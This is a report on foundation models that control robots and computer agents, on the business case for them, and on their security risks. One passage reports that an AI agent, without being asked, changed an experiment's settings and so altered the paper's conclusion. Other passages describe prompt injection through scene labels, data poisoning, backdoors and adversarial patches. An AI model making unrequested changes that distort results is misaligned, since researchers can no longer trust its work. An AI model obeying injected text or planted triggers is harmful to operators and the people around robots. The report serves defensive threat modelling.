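# Foundation models for sequential decision-making and their security risks

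## What a foundation model for decision-making is

A foundation model for sequential decision-making is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then use to choose actions, step by step, in many tasks. Some control robots, others operate computers by typing commands and clicking, and an older group learned to play dozens of video games from recordings. This report calls all of them "decision models".

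Foundation models for decision-making combine two lines of research that long had little to do with each other. Foundation models came from work on language and images, where a network learns from billions of words or pictures before engineers adapt it to particular jobs. Research on sequential decisions (reinforcement learning, planning and control) mostly started from scratch on each task. That approach produced systems that beat people at board games and Atari, but they needed a great deal of practice, and policies learned this way tend to generalise badly. In *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023) cite seven GPU-days of play to master a single Atari game. They argue that learning from articles, videos and recordings of other tasks should make this process more efficient.

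### The decision problem

Researchers usually write a sequential decision problem as a Markov decision process. At step t, the environment is in state s_t, and the agent takes an action a_t and receives a numerical reward r_t. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each available action in each state. In a decision model, the neural network is the policy. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, actions and sometimes rewards. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

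A maze with four nodes shows all the parts of a sequential decision problem. The agent can move from node A to B or C, from B to A or C, and from C to B or the goal, G. The state is the current node, and the action is the choice of the next one. Each step that starts outside G earns a reward of −1, so the return is minus the number of moves taken to reach G. The best policy from A is to move to C and then to G, for a return of −2. An agent that takes the path A, B, A, C, G gets −4.

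Real systems seldom have access to the full state. For example, a single frame from a car's camera does not show how fast the other cars are going (Wen, Lin et al., 2023, *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making*). The policy has to rely on current and earlier observations, so decision models usually take a history as input. The difference between state and observation also matters for security, because an attacker who can alter the camera image does not need to change the physical scene.

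A policy trained for one task has that task built into its weights, so a policy trained to reach one point in a maze has no input for choosing another. A model shared between tasks must take the task as an input, which may be a sentence, a picture of the goal, a demonstration or a desired return. Such a model is also usually trained in two stages. *Self-supervised Pretraining for Decision Foundation Model* (Liu, Jiao and Zhang, 2024) describes a pipeline that pre-trains the model on large and varied data, much of it unlabelled and of mediocre quality, then adapts it to a particular task with a smaller dataset that includes rewards or expert demonstrations. The two datasets may well come from different organisations.

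*Physical AI*, a robotics monograph by a Shanghai AI Laboratory team (2026), requires a foundation model to give a useful starting point for many tasks or operating conditions. A large parameter count or a natural-language interface does not show that a model does this. The monograph also separates three abilities that the word "generalises" can cover: doing a new task with no further data, after a few examples, or after large-scale retraining. Because the word is ambiguous, a buyer should ask which ability a vendor means.

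### Acting as sequence prediction

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. A trajectory is a sequence as well, so the same machinery works on it once engineers have cut the observations and actions into tokens. The simplest version is behavioural cloning. At each recorded step the network receives the history h_t, the current state or observation s_t and some description of the task, z. It gives every possible action a probability, and training lowers the loss

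L = − average over recorded steps of log p(a_t | h_t, s_t, z)

where a_t is the action that the demonstrator actually took. If the network gave that action a probability of 0.5, the step contributes 0.69 to the average; at 0.01 it contributes 4.6. Training therefore pushes probability towards whatever the recordings contain. The formula has no term for whether the recorded action was wise, safe or honestly recorded, and data poisoning depends on exactly that omission.

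Cloning has a more ordinary weakness: a faithful copy of mediocre behaviour is mediocre. One remedy came from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. For every step of a recording they computed the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come,

R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

and trained a network to predict the action with that number among its inputs:

p(a_t | desired return, past states and actions).

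Each time step becomes three tokens: return-to-go, state, and action. To run the model, the operator sets a target return and supplies the starting state. The network produces an action, the software subtracts the resulting reward from the target return, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends.

The maze shows how conditioning on return can produce better routes than those in the training data. Suppose the only recordings are aimless walks, such as A, B, A, C, G. The returns-to-go for this walk are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The first visit to A pairs −4 with a move to B, and the second pairs −2 with a move to C. Plain cloning on many such walks would produce each move from A about equally often. A network conditioned on return learns to associate a return-to-go of −2 at A with the move to C, so requesting −2 produces the shortest route. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on a fixed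 graph, with random walks as the only training data, and got optimal paths.

On simulated walking and running tasks, scored so that an expert gets 100, Chen and colleagues' return-conditioned model averaged 74.7, while plain cloning averaged 46.4. They also tried cloning only the best-scoring part of the data. Where data was plentiful, this did about as well as their model on most tasks, though it isn't a practical alternative because finding the right part takes trials in the environment. The return label therefore works largely as a filter on what the model imitates, so anyone who can falsify the reward labels can influence what it imitates.

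### Turning movements into tokens

Joint commands are continuous values, so a model that outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary can't produce them directly. The common fix is to divide the range of each command into bins and give each bin a token. For example, if a command ranges from −1 to 1 and the range is split into 256 equal bins, each bin is 2/256 wide, or about 0.008. A command of 0.30 falls in bin 166, counting from zero. The model outputs the token for that bin, and the software converts it to the bin's midpoint, 0.3008. The rounding error is never more than half a bin, about 0.004. If the range from −1 to 1 represents 180 degrees of rotation, the joint moves in steps of about 0.7 degrees.

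*RT-2* (2023), a robot model from Google, used this scheme and wrote each action as eight integers. During robot tasks, its software restricted the output to valid action tokens. *OpenVLA* (2024), whose weights anyone can download, used the same scheme. Its bins run from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training actions, so that a few extreme movements do not stretch them. Its action tokens overwrite the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary, as they did in one version of RT-2. According to *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026), uniform binning is still widely used and normally relies on statistics specific to each dataset, so a token has no fixed physical meaning. Replacing the file that holds those statistics makes the same tokens move the arm differently, so that file needs as much protection as the weights.

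Using bins is also slow, because each number needs its own token. Most current robot models predict a chunk of many future steps at once, which limits the build-up of errors and makes the motion smoother. With eight numbers per step and 50 steps per chunk, the model has to decode 400 tokens one after another. Engineers have addressed this by compressing the chunk before splitting it into tokens, or by building models that don't output actions as tokens.

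### Trajectory models

The first of the three main families was trained mostly on recordings of control tasks. Its best-known models date from 2022 and are no longer current, but much of the later work followed their pattern.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a single DeepMind network with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 604 tasks that included Atari games, simulated robots, a real arm that stacks blocks, image captioning and chat. Gato takes in text, image patches, joint readings and button presses as one sequence, with continuous values sorted into 1,024 bins. It outputs text or actions, and the training loss counts only those parts of the sequence. The control data came mostly from specialist agents, each trained on its own task, and the team kept only episodes whose return was at least 80% of the expert's.

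Many of the 604 tasks have similar inputs, so the model needs context to identify the current task. During training, the team added part of another episode of the same task to the start of a quarter of the sequences. In the control tests, they prompted the model with a successful demonstration. Gato then received an observation and sampled an action token by token. The software decoded the action and sent it to the game or robot, which returned the next observation, and the cycle repeated. Gato exceeded half the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

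The Multi-Game Decision Transformer took the opposite view of data quality. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model on 41 Atari games with 4.1 billion recorded steps from agents at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert, and filtered out nothing. It takes in the last four game frames with their returns, actions and rewards, and puts out a predicted return, then an action, then a reward. Straight imitation of such a mixture would have given mixed play. At each step, therefore, the software samples a return from the model's own predictions, tilted towards high values by the score

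log p(R) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low), with κ = 10,

and then samples an action to match. The first term keeps the return plausible and the second makes it ambitious. No one has to pick a target by hand. The result averaged 126% of a human score, although specialists trained on a single game still did better.

Much of the ongoing work in this line concerns what to condition on instead of the desired return. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists successors that condition on fragments of demonstrations, future states, or a learned description of the task, and takes them as a sign that the conditioning information is central to how well such policies generalise.

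### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, an instruction in words and usually the robot's joint readings, and outputs numbers that drive the motors. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a VLA that runs on the robot itself, lists all three inputs and that output.

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a vision-language model trained on web images and text and training it further on robot demonstrations. In the usual design, as *Physical AI* describes it, a vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens, a language backbone (2 to 7 billion parameters in open models) processes them together with the instruction, and an output module produces the actions. Web training provides knowledge that robot data lacks. For example, RT-2 could pick out an object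 that might serve as a hammer, though it had not learned this from robot data. But web training cannot provide experience of contact and force, so a VLA may interpret an instruction correctly and still be unable to produce a movement that carries it out.

The output module is where designs have changed most. Early VLAs put out binned tokens, and more recent ones attach a separate generator for continuous movements, as *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) sums up the shift. A well-known case is π0, which joins a 3-billion-parameter backbone to an "action expert" of 300 million parameters trained by flow matching. In training, the software blends a recorded chunk of actions A with random noise ε,

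A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1,

and the expert learns to predict the direction A − ε, which leads from the noise to the recorded movement. In use it starts from pure noise and takes a few small steps along the predicted direction. The output is a smooth chunk of real numbers with no bins. Its successor π0.5 uses both methods, with tokens in pre-training and flow matching added afterwards.

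A security monitor can record the explicit probability that a token model gives each action token, but a flow-matching expert outputs a movement without an explicit probability.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent takes in text, and often screenshots: the user's request, a description of the available tools, and the results of earlier steps. It outputs text, part of which the surrounding software treats as a command, such as a web search, a program to run or a click on the screen. The software carries out the command and appends the result to the sequence. In the terms of the maze, the state is the condition of the computer and everything connected to it, the observation is the text or picture that comes back, the action is the tool call, and the trajectory is the transcript. Yang and colleagues described the internet as this kind of environment in 2023.

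Such an agent needs no bins, because its commands are already text. But the user's request and the contents of a web page arrive as tokens in the same sequence, and the network has no separate input reserved for instructions. Developers train models to give some parts of the sequence more authority than others, but this learned behaviour can fail.

The families overlap. Gato could chat as well as stack blocks, and a robot can have a language-model agent in charge of it.

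### A planner above, a motor policy below

Robot builders now commonly use a large reasoning model to plan a job and a vision-language-action model (VLA) to carry it out. The VLA handles the next second or so of movement well but is weaker at jobs with many stages. The reasoning model can plan those jobs but is too slow to control a robot's hand.

Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026, is an example. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents three models: a VLA, also called Gemini Robotics 2, that can control a whole humanoid; the smaller On-Device 2; and Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"). ER 2 plans but never moves anything directly. It takes text, images, video and audio as input and outputs only text (*Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card, Google DeepMind, 2026).

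*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the process for developers. The developer first declares the lower-level controls, such as a VLA or a navigation interface, as tools. ER 2 receives the user's request and a continuous video feed, breaks the job into stages and calls the VLA for the first one. The VLA turns the instruction and images into motor commands. Meanwhile, ER 2 uses the video to judge whether the stage has succeeded, then calls the next tool or tries again. In one of Parada's examples, a humanoid is told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps and sets it down in the bin.

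Google DeepMind recommends running ordinary low-level controllers below the VLA to handle balance, force and collision-free motion, along with safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Its terms prohibit using ER 2 for safety-critical work such as healthcare and transportation.

ER 2 is a language-model agent. It can call Google Search or any function that the developer defines, and Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, lists code execution and computer use among its capabilities. Text from the open web can therefore reach a model that gives instructions to a robot. But the planner's output is text, so an operator can log, read and check it before anything moves. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, another two-level system, the upper model instead passes internal numerical features, which no one can read as an instruction, to a lower model that runs at 120 cycles a second.

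### What world models add

All the models described so far choose the next action. A world model predicts what will be observed after a given action. The same recordings can train both, because Yang and colleagues show that the probability of a trajectory can be written as a product over steps of three factors: the probability of the next state given the history, the probability of the action given the history and that state, and the probability of the reward that follows. The second factor is the policy, and the other two make up a world model. Among early transformer models, Decision Transformer learned the policy, and Trajectory Transformer learned the whole sequence and so could serve as a world model.

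Developers use such predictions in several ways. A planner can propose a set of movements, run each through the world model and carry out the one with the best predicted result. A world model can also generate practice data, which is cheaper than collecting it on real robots. It can also generate an image of the desired outcome for the policy to aim at, as in π0.7, a recent model in the π0 family. Some systems instead generate a video of the task being completed, and a second model works out which actions would produce it.

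World models appeal to robotics researchers because their predictive part can be trained on ordinary video, which shows motion but records no motor commands. However, video also leaves out forces and contact, and a convincing image of a finished task does not show that the robot can reach that state. *Physical AI* therefore calls for comparing real outcomes with and without the world model, because better predictions may not lead to better decisions. A world model also gives attackers another component to corrupt, and its errors pass into the plans or training data made from it.

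### Terms for the security work

A trust boundary is a point where information from a less trusted source enters a part of the system that acts on it, such as when a web page enters an agent's context or a contractor's demonstrations enter a training set.

Some attacks change what the model has learned or stored. Poisoning alters training data or stored memory so that the model learns or follows behaviour the attacker wants. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning data or by tampering directly with the weights. Without the trigger, the model can perform as well as a clean one, so a good score on ordinary tests is weak evidence that no backdoor exists.

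Other attacks manipulate the model's inputs without changing the model. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, computed to make a model act wrongly when the pattern is in its camera's view. Prompt injection is an attack on the user that places instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's instructions. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes input that gets the model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

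How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, and so can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the action. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, so they have to search by trial and error, or compute an attack on a similar open model that may also work on the target. If a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone who wants to attack the robots that run it has white-box access.

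A runtime guard is a check outside the model that can block or change an action before the system carries it out. It may be as simple as a speed limit on a robot arm or a list of permitted commands.

The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. A case can be either a single attempt or a whole scenario. Suppose testers try ten injected messages in each of 100 scenarios. Exactly one message works in each of 60 scenarios, and none work in the rest. The rate is 6% if each attempt counts as a case (60 of 1,000) and 60% if each scenario does. Both figures are correct, so a vendor and a critic could quote different rates for the same test.

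## Deciding whether to rely on a shared model

An organisation considering a decision model can usually get the work done another way, such as with human staff, an ordinary industrial robot or software written for that one task. Vendors give four main reasons to switch: one model can handle many tasks and robot bodies, each new task needs little new data, staff can give instructions in plain language, and performance improves when the vendor ships an update. Some evidence supports each claim, but most of it comes from the vendors.

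### How far the figures support the sales case

According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the same saved version of Gemini Robotics 2 controlled an Apollo 2 humanoid with two different makes of hand and a two-armed Franka robot with a gripper. DeepMind's own success rates ranged from 32% to 92% across the hand tasks and from 74% to 90% across the gripper tasks. Because the rates vary so much by task, an average would be of little use to a buyer compared with the rate for a task similar to their own.

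Parada says that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. According to Google DeepMind's model card, success after adaptation rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on a robot called SO101 as the hours per task increased, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another called Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. This is a big improvement, but the new version still fails nearly half of its attempts on SO101 and about a quarter on Dexmate. The card also lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as known weaknesses.

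Even so, 200 examples is not many. According to *Helix*, a 2025 announcement by the Californian humanoid maker Figure, teaching a robot one new behaviour usually takes hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations. Google DeepMind (2025) said that an earlier on-device model could learn a new task from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. Both companies were promoting their own products, and learning a new task is different from learning to control a new body, but a tenfold saving in data seems plausible.

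The number of examples needed to adapt a model doesn't include the attempts needed to test it. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. A buyer could easily spend longer testing the adapted model than adapting it.

Figure has published a more direct test of whether skills carry over to new places. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company sent its robots into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Figure kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same, so the comparison is decent evidence that the human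 data helped. However, the robots had already trained on these tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to them.

Human data matters because robot data is scarce. Lin, Arora and colleagues attribute the limited generalisation of large robot models to gaps in the available robot recordings in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that adding human data helped only once the model's pre-training was large and varied enough. Some of them work at Physical Intelligence, which develops such models. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports more than 16 million videos uploaded by its network of paid contributors. Few buyers could collect similar data, which is probably the best argument for sharing a model, but collecting it this way also means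 that many outsiders supply the training data.

The main argument for plain-language instructions is convenience. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* product page says users can redirect a robot without technical language, and calls this "ideal" for hazardous environments. Buyers should compare that claim with the terms for the accompanying planner, ER 2, which rule out safety-critical work. A robot that accepts plain-language instructions from a shift supervisor may also accept them from anyone else whose words reach it.

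Updates come quickly. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a new version on 10 November, a little over three months after Gemini Robotics 2. In DeepMind's laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier baselines, depending on the type of task, and speed rose by 20% to 30%, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A relative gain of 100% could take a task from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. Only the second might change a purchasing decision, so buyers should ask for the absolute rates.

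### Pilots, plans and routine use

Gemini Robotics 2.5 has also been tested in factories. Apptronik put its Apollo 2 humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where it picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in containers in the order needed on the line. ER tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands, with a 96% success rate. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

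The 96% figure comes from the sellers, who did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, as 宋 (2026) notes in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. Apptronik's chief executive said that performance fell only slightly on the real line and improved markedly after a few weeks of further training. A few weeks is short for an automation project, but much longer than the few hours DeepMind quotes for adapting its on-device model to a new robot.

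A 96% success rate means one failure in every 25 attempts. BMW published volumes for its earlier pilot at its plant in South Carolina, where Salvador reports that a Figure 02 humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour. At that pace, a robot with a 96% success rate would fail about three times an hour. That would hardly matter if the robot dropped brackets and picked them up again, but it would probably end the project if each failure stopped the line. The price of a robot also doesn't include the extra safety barriers and partitions BMW installed or the improvements it made to the plant's 5G coverage.

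Nomagic, a Warsaw company that makes warehouse robots, is further along. It has put a VLA into live operations with paying customers, and says the model roughly halved how often a human has to step in (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). This is the clearest case here of routine use, though the figure again comes from the seller. Halving the rate matters much more if the robots used to stall every ten minutes than if they stalled once a day. Nomagic is also trying to master its own kind of work before pursuing generality, so its success is little evidence of whether one model can do everything.

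Two other announcements concern future systems and are not yet evidence of performance. GXO, a logistics company, and Apptronik intend to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years, depending on trials beginning in 2027 and on agreed targets for productivity and safety (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Siemens is developing robots that unpack factory deliveries, along with AI agents that schedule production (Daws, *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*, 2026). In this design, a digital twin (a simulated copy of the plant) checks each schedule before release.

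Home robots are at an even earlier stage. 1X is taking orders for its NEO robot at $20,000 and says the robot will arrive with basic autonomy. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise harder jobs. This may be a sensible way to sell an unfinished product, but buyers comparing costs should count the expert as labour, and security reviewers should treat the expert as someone with access to the house.

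### The alternatives

A single-task policy is a neural network that an organisation trains on demonstrations of one job. It may need far more demonstrations than an adapted decision model, but the organisation can know where every demonstration came from, and a flaw in the policy affects only that job. Specialisation can also give better results, as it did on the Atari games. However, many "in-house" policies start from a public pre-trained network and inherit its flaws.

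A conventional controller follows rules that engineers wrote, such as a fixed path for the arm or a formula that corrects its position from sensor readings. This works well when parts arrive in the same place every time. Engineers can set explicit limits, such as a maximum speed, and test the program against them, and no text on a label will change what the controller does. Industrial robotics as a whole is well established. Salvador cites the International Federation of Robotics' count of five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, which includes robots running any kind of software. Conventional controllers handle variety poorly, because nobody can write down a path for every way that a duvet might lie on a bed.

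The newest option is to have a general language model write the control program, then have people check it before it runs. 钛媒体's *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付*, a Chinese trade analysis from October 2026, describes how the startup MicroFactory does this with Claude Opus and GPT-6 Astra. An agent works out the goal, chooses a control method and writes the code. A fixed program with its own vision software then does the repetitive work, and the agent is used again only when something happens that the program cannot handle. MicroFactory's founder said that at one customer the robot assembled electronics for an hour and a half without an error. That is a seller's account of a very short run, and long-term yield and the rate of human intervention would be more informative.

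MicroFactory's finished program runs locally, so the customer pays for the general model mainly while setting up or changing a production line, and changes to that model don't affect the running program. For picking up screws, the team gave up on clever software and bought an automatic feeder for about $300. Rearranging the workplace is sometimes the cheapest way to make a task easy enough for a conventional machine.

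Generated code does need the check. 钛媒体 also describes how Poke & Wiggle, a robotics research platform, had Claude Opus 5.5 try to reproduce the main findings of ten robotics papers. One of them involved the direction-scale method for turning movements into tokens. On the first attempt, the agent widened the range of movements that the tokens covered without being asked, and the method showed no advantage over ordinary binning (45.3% success against 46.0%). When the researchers told it to restore the paper's setting, binning fell to 32.0% while the new method stayed at 45.3%. The agent's change had improved the baseline enough to change the experiment's conclusion, and checking only that the code ran would not have revealed this.

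These approaches combine well. A factory could use a fixed program at stations where nothing varies, a VLA for soft or jumbled objects, and a language-model agent to organise the work. 钛媒体 cites July 2026 research by Anthropic that compared several ways of connecting a general model to a robot: controlling it directly, writing code for it, supervising an existing policy and training a new one. Performance depended heavily on the method of connection. A buyer should therefore compare complete systems on its own task, including a cheap conventional one. Where the work is stable, the conventional system will often be the better choice. A decision model is worth using where the work is difficult only because it varies, and the realistic alternative there is usually to have a person do it.

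### One flaw, many users

The performance figures apply to one buyer at a time. If many organisations use the same model, or one organisation uses it everywhere, failures are no longer independent.

When many models are adapted from one base model, improvements to it spread widely, but every adapted model can also inherit its defects. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, called this shared dependence homogenisation. The related term "algorithmic monoculture" compares it to a field planted with one strain of crop, which a single disease can destroy.

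Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate judgement. If both use the algorithm, they get identical rankings, so the firm that picks second has to take the next name on the same list, mistakes included, without the benefit of an independent ranking. Each firm can be right to prefer the algorithm, and the two together can still end up with worse hires. Ten factories sorting their own brackets would not suffer this loss, because they are not competing for the same candidates, but they would still share the model's mistakes.

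The size of the problem is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a company has ten sites, and each has a 2% chance per year that an attacker compromises its model. The expected number of compromised sites is

10 × 0.02 = 0.2 per year.

This is true whether or not the sites share a model, because expected values add even when events are linked. If every compromise causes the same loss, the average total loss is also the same with or without sharing.

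If the ten sites use unrelated models and their compromises are independent, the chance that all ten are compromised in one year is 0.02 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 100 million billion. If they share one model, and any compromise reaches every copy, the chance is 2%.

The chance that at least one site has an incident in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with independent models and 2% with a shared model. The company with the shared model will therefore have more years without an incident, and its managers may conclude that they made the safer choice.

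How much it matters that sites share a model depends on how losses build up. Suppose the company can cope with losing any two sites, because the others have spare capacity, but misses its deliveries if it loses three or more. It would miss them in about 0.09% of years with independent models and in 2% with the shared model, which is roughly 23 times as often. Sharing a model matters much less to a company with no spare capacity, whose losses grow with each site it loses.

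Real cases lie between these extremes. If q is the yearly chance of a compromise that reaches every site, and the rest of each site's 2% risk comes from local causes such as a stolen password, then the chance of losing all ten sites in a year is almost exactly q, because ten local failures in one year are so unlikely. If half of each site's risk is shared, q is about 1%. A security team can therefore usefully ask how much of the risk comes from causes that all the sites share.

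Systems built on the same base model may or may not fail together. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems with common components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made the outcomes more alike, but the effect of sharing a foundation model was mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. The tests used fairness benchmarks and involved no attacker, so they are only a rough guide to robots. Systems bought from two vendors may also fail together, because both vendors may have started from the same vision-language model or the same public recordings, and some adversarial patches work on several models.

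There is a good reply to all this, which is that a shared model also lets one fix protect everyone. With ten unrelated models, ten teams each have to find the flaw, repair it and test the repair, and the slowest team stays exposed longest. A large vendor can afford specialists that no single site could hire, and it sees attacks on all its customers. DeepMind's latest test of jailbreaks against robots shows the kind of gain that a vendor can pass on: 凤凰网科技 reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for ER 2. (Both the test and the scores are DeepMind's.)

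The example should therefore not assume that the yearly risk stays at 2%. If the vendor's better security cuts it to 0.5% per site, the expected number of compromised sites falls from 0.2 to 0.05, which would be enough for many companies to choose the shared model. The chance of losing all ten sites together is still 0.5%, far more than with independent models. A company can reasonably accept this risk if it could survive losing all ten, but a hospital network or a power company may not be able to.

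### Updates and lost skills

A fix protects everyone only after somebody has found the flaw, and it reaches customers through the same channel as every other change. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it within about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. No attacker was involved, but anyone who gained control of such a channel could do the same thing on purpose.

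Updates to decision models are harder to examine than updates to ordinary software. An engineer with access to a program's source code can read the lines that changed. A new set of weights has billions of changed numbers, and a customer who uses the model over the internet may not receive even those. The customer can only test how the new version behaves. Average scores are a poor substitute, because a version that improves on most of a vendor's 200 tasks may still be worse at the one the customer needs. Small changes can also have large effects. In Poke & Wiggle's experiment, altering one setting moved the baseline by 14 percentage points. Before signing, a buyer should find out whether it can refuse an update, keep using the old version while it tests the new one, and go back if the new one fails. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage when a bad version gets through.

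Over a longer period, dependence also erodes a buyer's ability to work without the model. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that automation leaves people to handle the unusual and difficult cases while taking away the everyday practice that kept them good at the job. A warehouse that has used a VLA for three years may have nobody left who can program the old robot cell, and the old program may no longer fit the shelves. A fallback controller is of little use if nobody has run it since installation. The remedy is to keep some people in practice and do the work without the model for a few shifts a year. The comparison should include the cost of this from the start, because the savings from a decision model look largest when the buyer assumes the model will always be available.

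## Mapping who can influence the model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they could access and what they could achieve. Fairly few people can attack a conventional industrial robot, because they generally have to get into its controller or the surrounding network. A decision model takes in text, images and notes from earlier jobs, and uses them to control physical movement. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that such content can acquire "physical authority". An attacker may therefore be able to influence the model by placing a printed label in front of the camera, without breaking into the controller or network.

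CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, warns that attackers can manipulate AI data, models and deployment software. It adds that ordinary security measures such as access control, auditing and encryption still apply. The guidance describes language models as typically running on business networks, away from the machinery. That description doesn't fit a robot with a language-model planner, because the planner's text output controls the robot's movement.

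### An invented warehouse

Suppose a company runs ten robots in a warehouse, each with an arm on a wheeled base. It rents a planner as a cloud service. The planner reads a supervisor's request, video from the robots and the ceiling cameras, the stock records, and a memory store that holds notes from earlier shifts. It then writes short instructions, which a VLA on each robot turns into movement. The robots' vendor sends out new VLA weights every few months.

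The company can start by drawing the parts of this system, with an arrow for each flow of information. It can then mark each trust boundary that an arrow crosses.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) draws such a map for a similar system with one ground robot, an on-site server and a cloud planner. It puts one boundary around the server and another around the robot, and identifies six places where information crosses: the links with the user, the cloud planner, an outside camera and outside services, the wireless link between server and robot, and the robot's contact with its surroundings. It then applies STRIDE to each crossing, a standard checklist of six threats: false identity, tampering, deniable actions, information leaks, loss of service and unauthorised privileges.

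In their design, nothing between the user's screen and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. Safety depends entirely on the cloud model refusing bad requests, which an attacker would try to prevent. The team did this analysis on paper, but based each chain of events on published attacks. The analysis left out groups of robots and tampering with the model before delivery, both of which the warehouse has to consider.

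The same kind of map works for an agent that only operates a computer. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), user messages, retrieved documents, earlier memory and tool results all enter the prompt, and the model outputs a structured action.

### Finding where the attacker gets in

Liu and colleagues define an attack surface as the earliest boundary at which an attacker can act directly on the system's information and make it untrustworthy. They describe each attack with four entries,

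A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

where B₀ is the first boundary crossed, M is the mechanism, P is the path through later parts of the system and E is the final effect.

Suppose a robot takes a pallet of phones to the wrong loading dock. A dishonest supplier could have caused this with a box label that the planner treated as an instruction. In that case, B₀ is the text in front of the camera, M is prompt injection, P runs through the plan and the instruction to the VLA, and E is the misplaced pallet.

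Someone with a login to the stock system could have got the same result by changing the pallet's destination in the records. The planner would then have followed the supervisor's genuine request using false data. Or a contractor could have slipped altered demonstrations into the vendor's training data months earlier, so that the VLA would head for that dock whenever a certain object was in view.

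The remedies have almost nothing in common. Addressing the label means limiting what text in the scene is allowed to change. The stock record needs tighter permissions and a cross-check, and the demonstrations require inspecting the training data. A company that recorded only "robot went to the wrong dock" would probably add a check on docks, but attackers could keep using the same openings for something else.

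### Twelve places of entry

Liu and colleagues sort the possible entry points into twelve surfaces, which they group in five layers.

The development layer has a single surface, which covers training data, weights and third-party components. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that VLAs usually learn from demonstrations from varied and possibly unvetted sources. One well-known collection combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. An attacker who tampers with the data, weights or components may complete that work before the warehouse buys its first robot.

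Five surfaces concern incoming information:

- **User instructions** arrive through the channel that has the right to set the task, such as the supervisor's screen.
- **Context and memory** include notes from earlier shifts, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls.
- **Text and signs in the scene** include labels, screens and QR codes that the camera reads correctly.
- **Cameras and other sensors** are the point of entry when the attacker distorts the signal itself, for example with an adversarial patch, light or sound.
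- **World state** means structured facts such as pallet locations, joint positions and reports that a step has succeeded.

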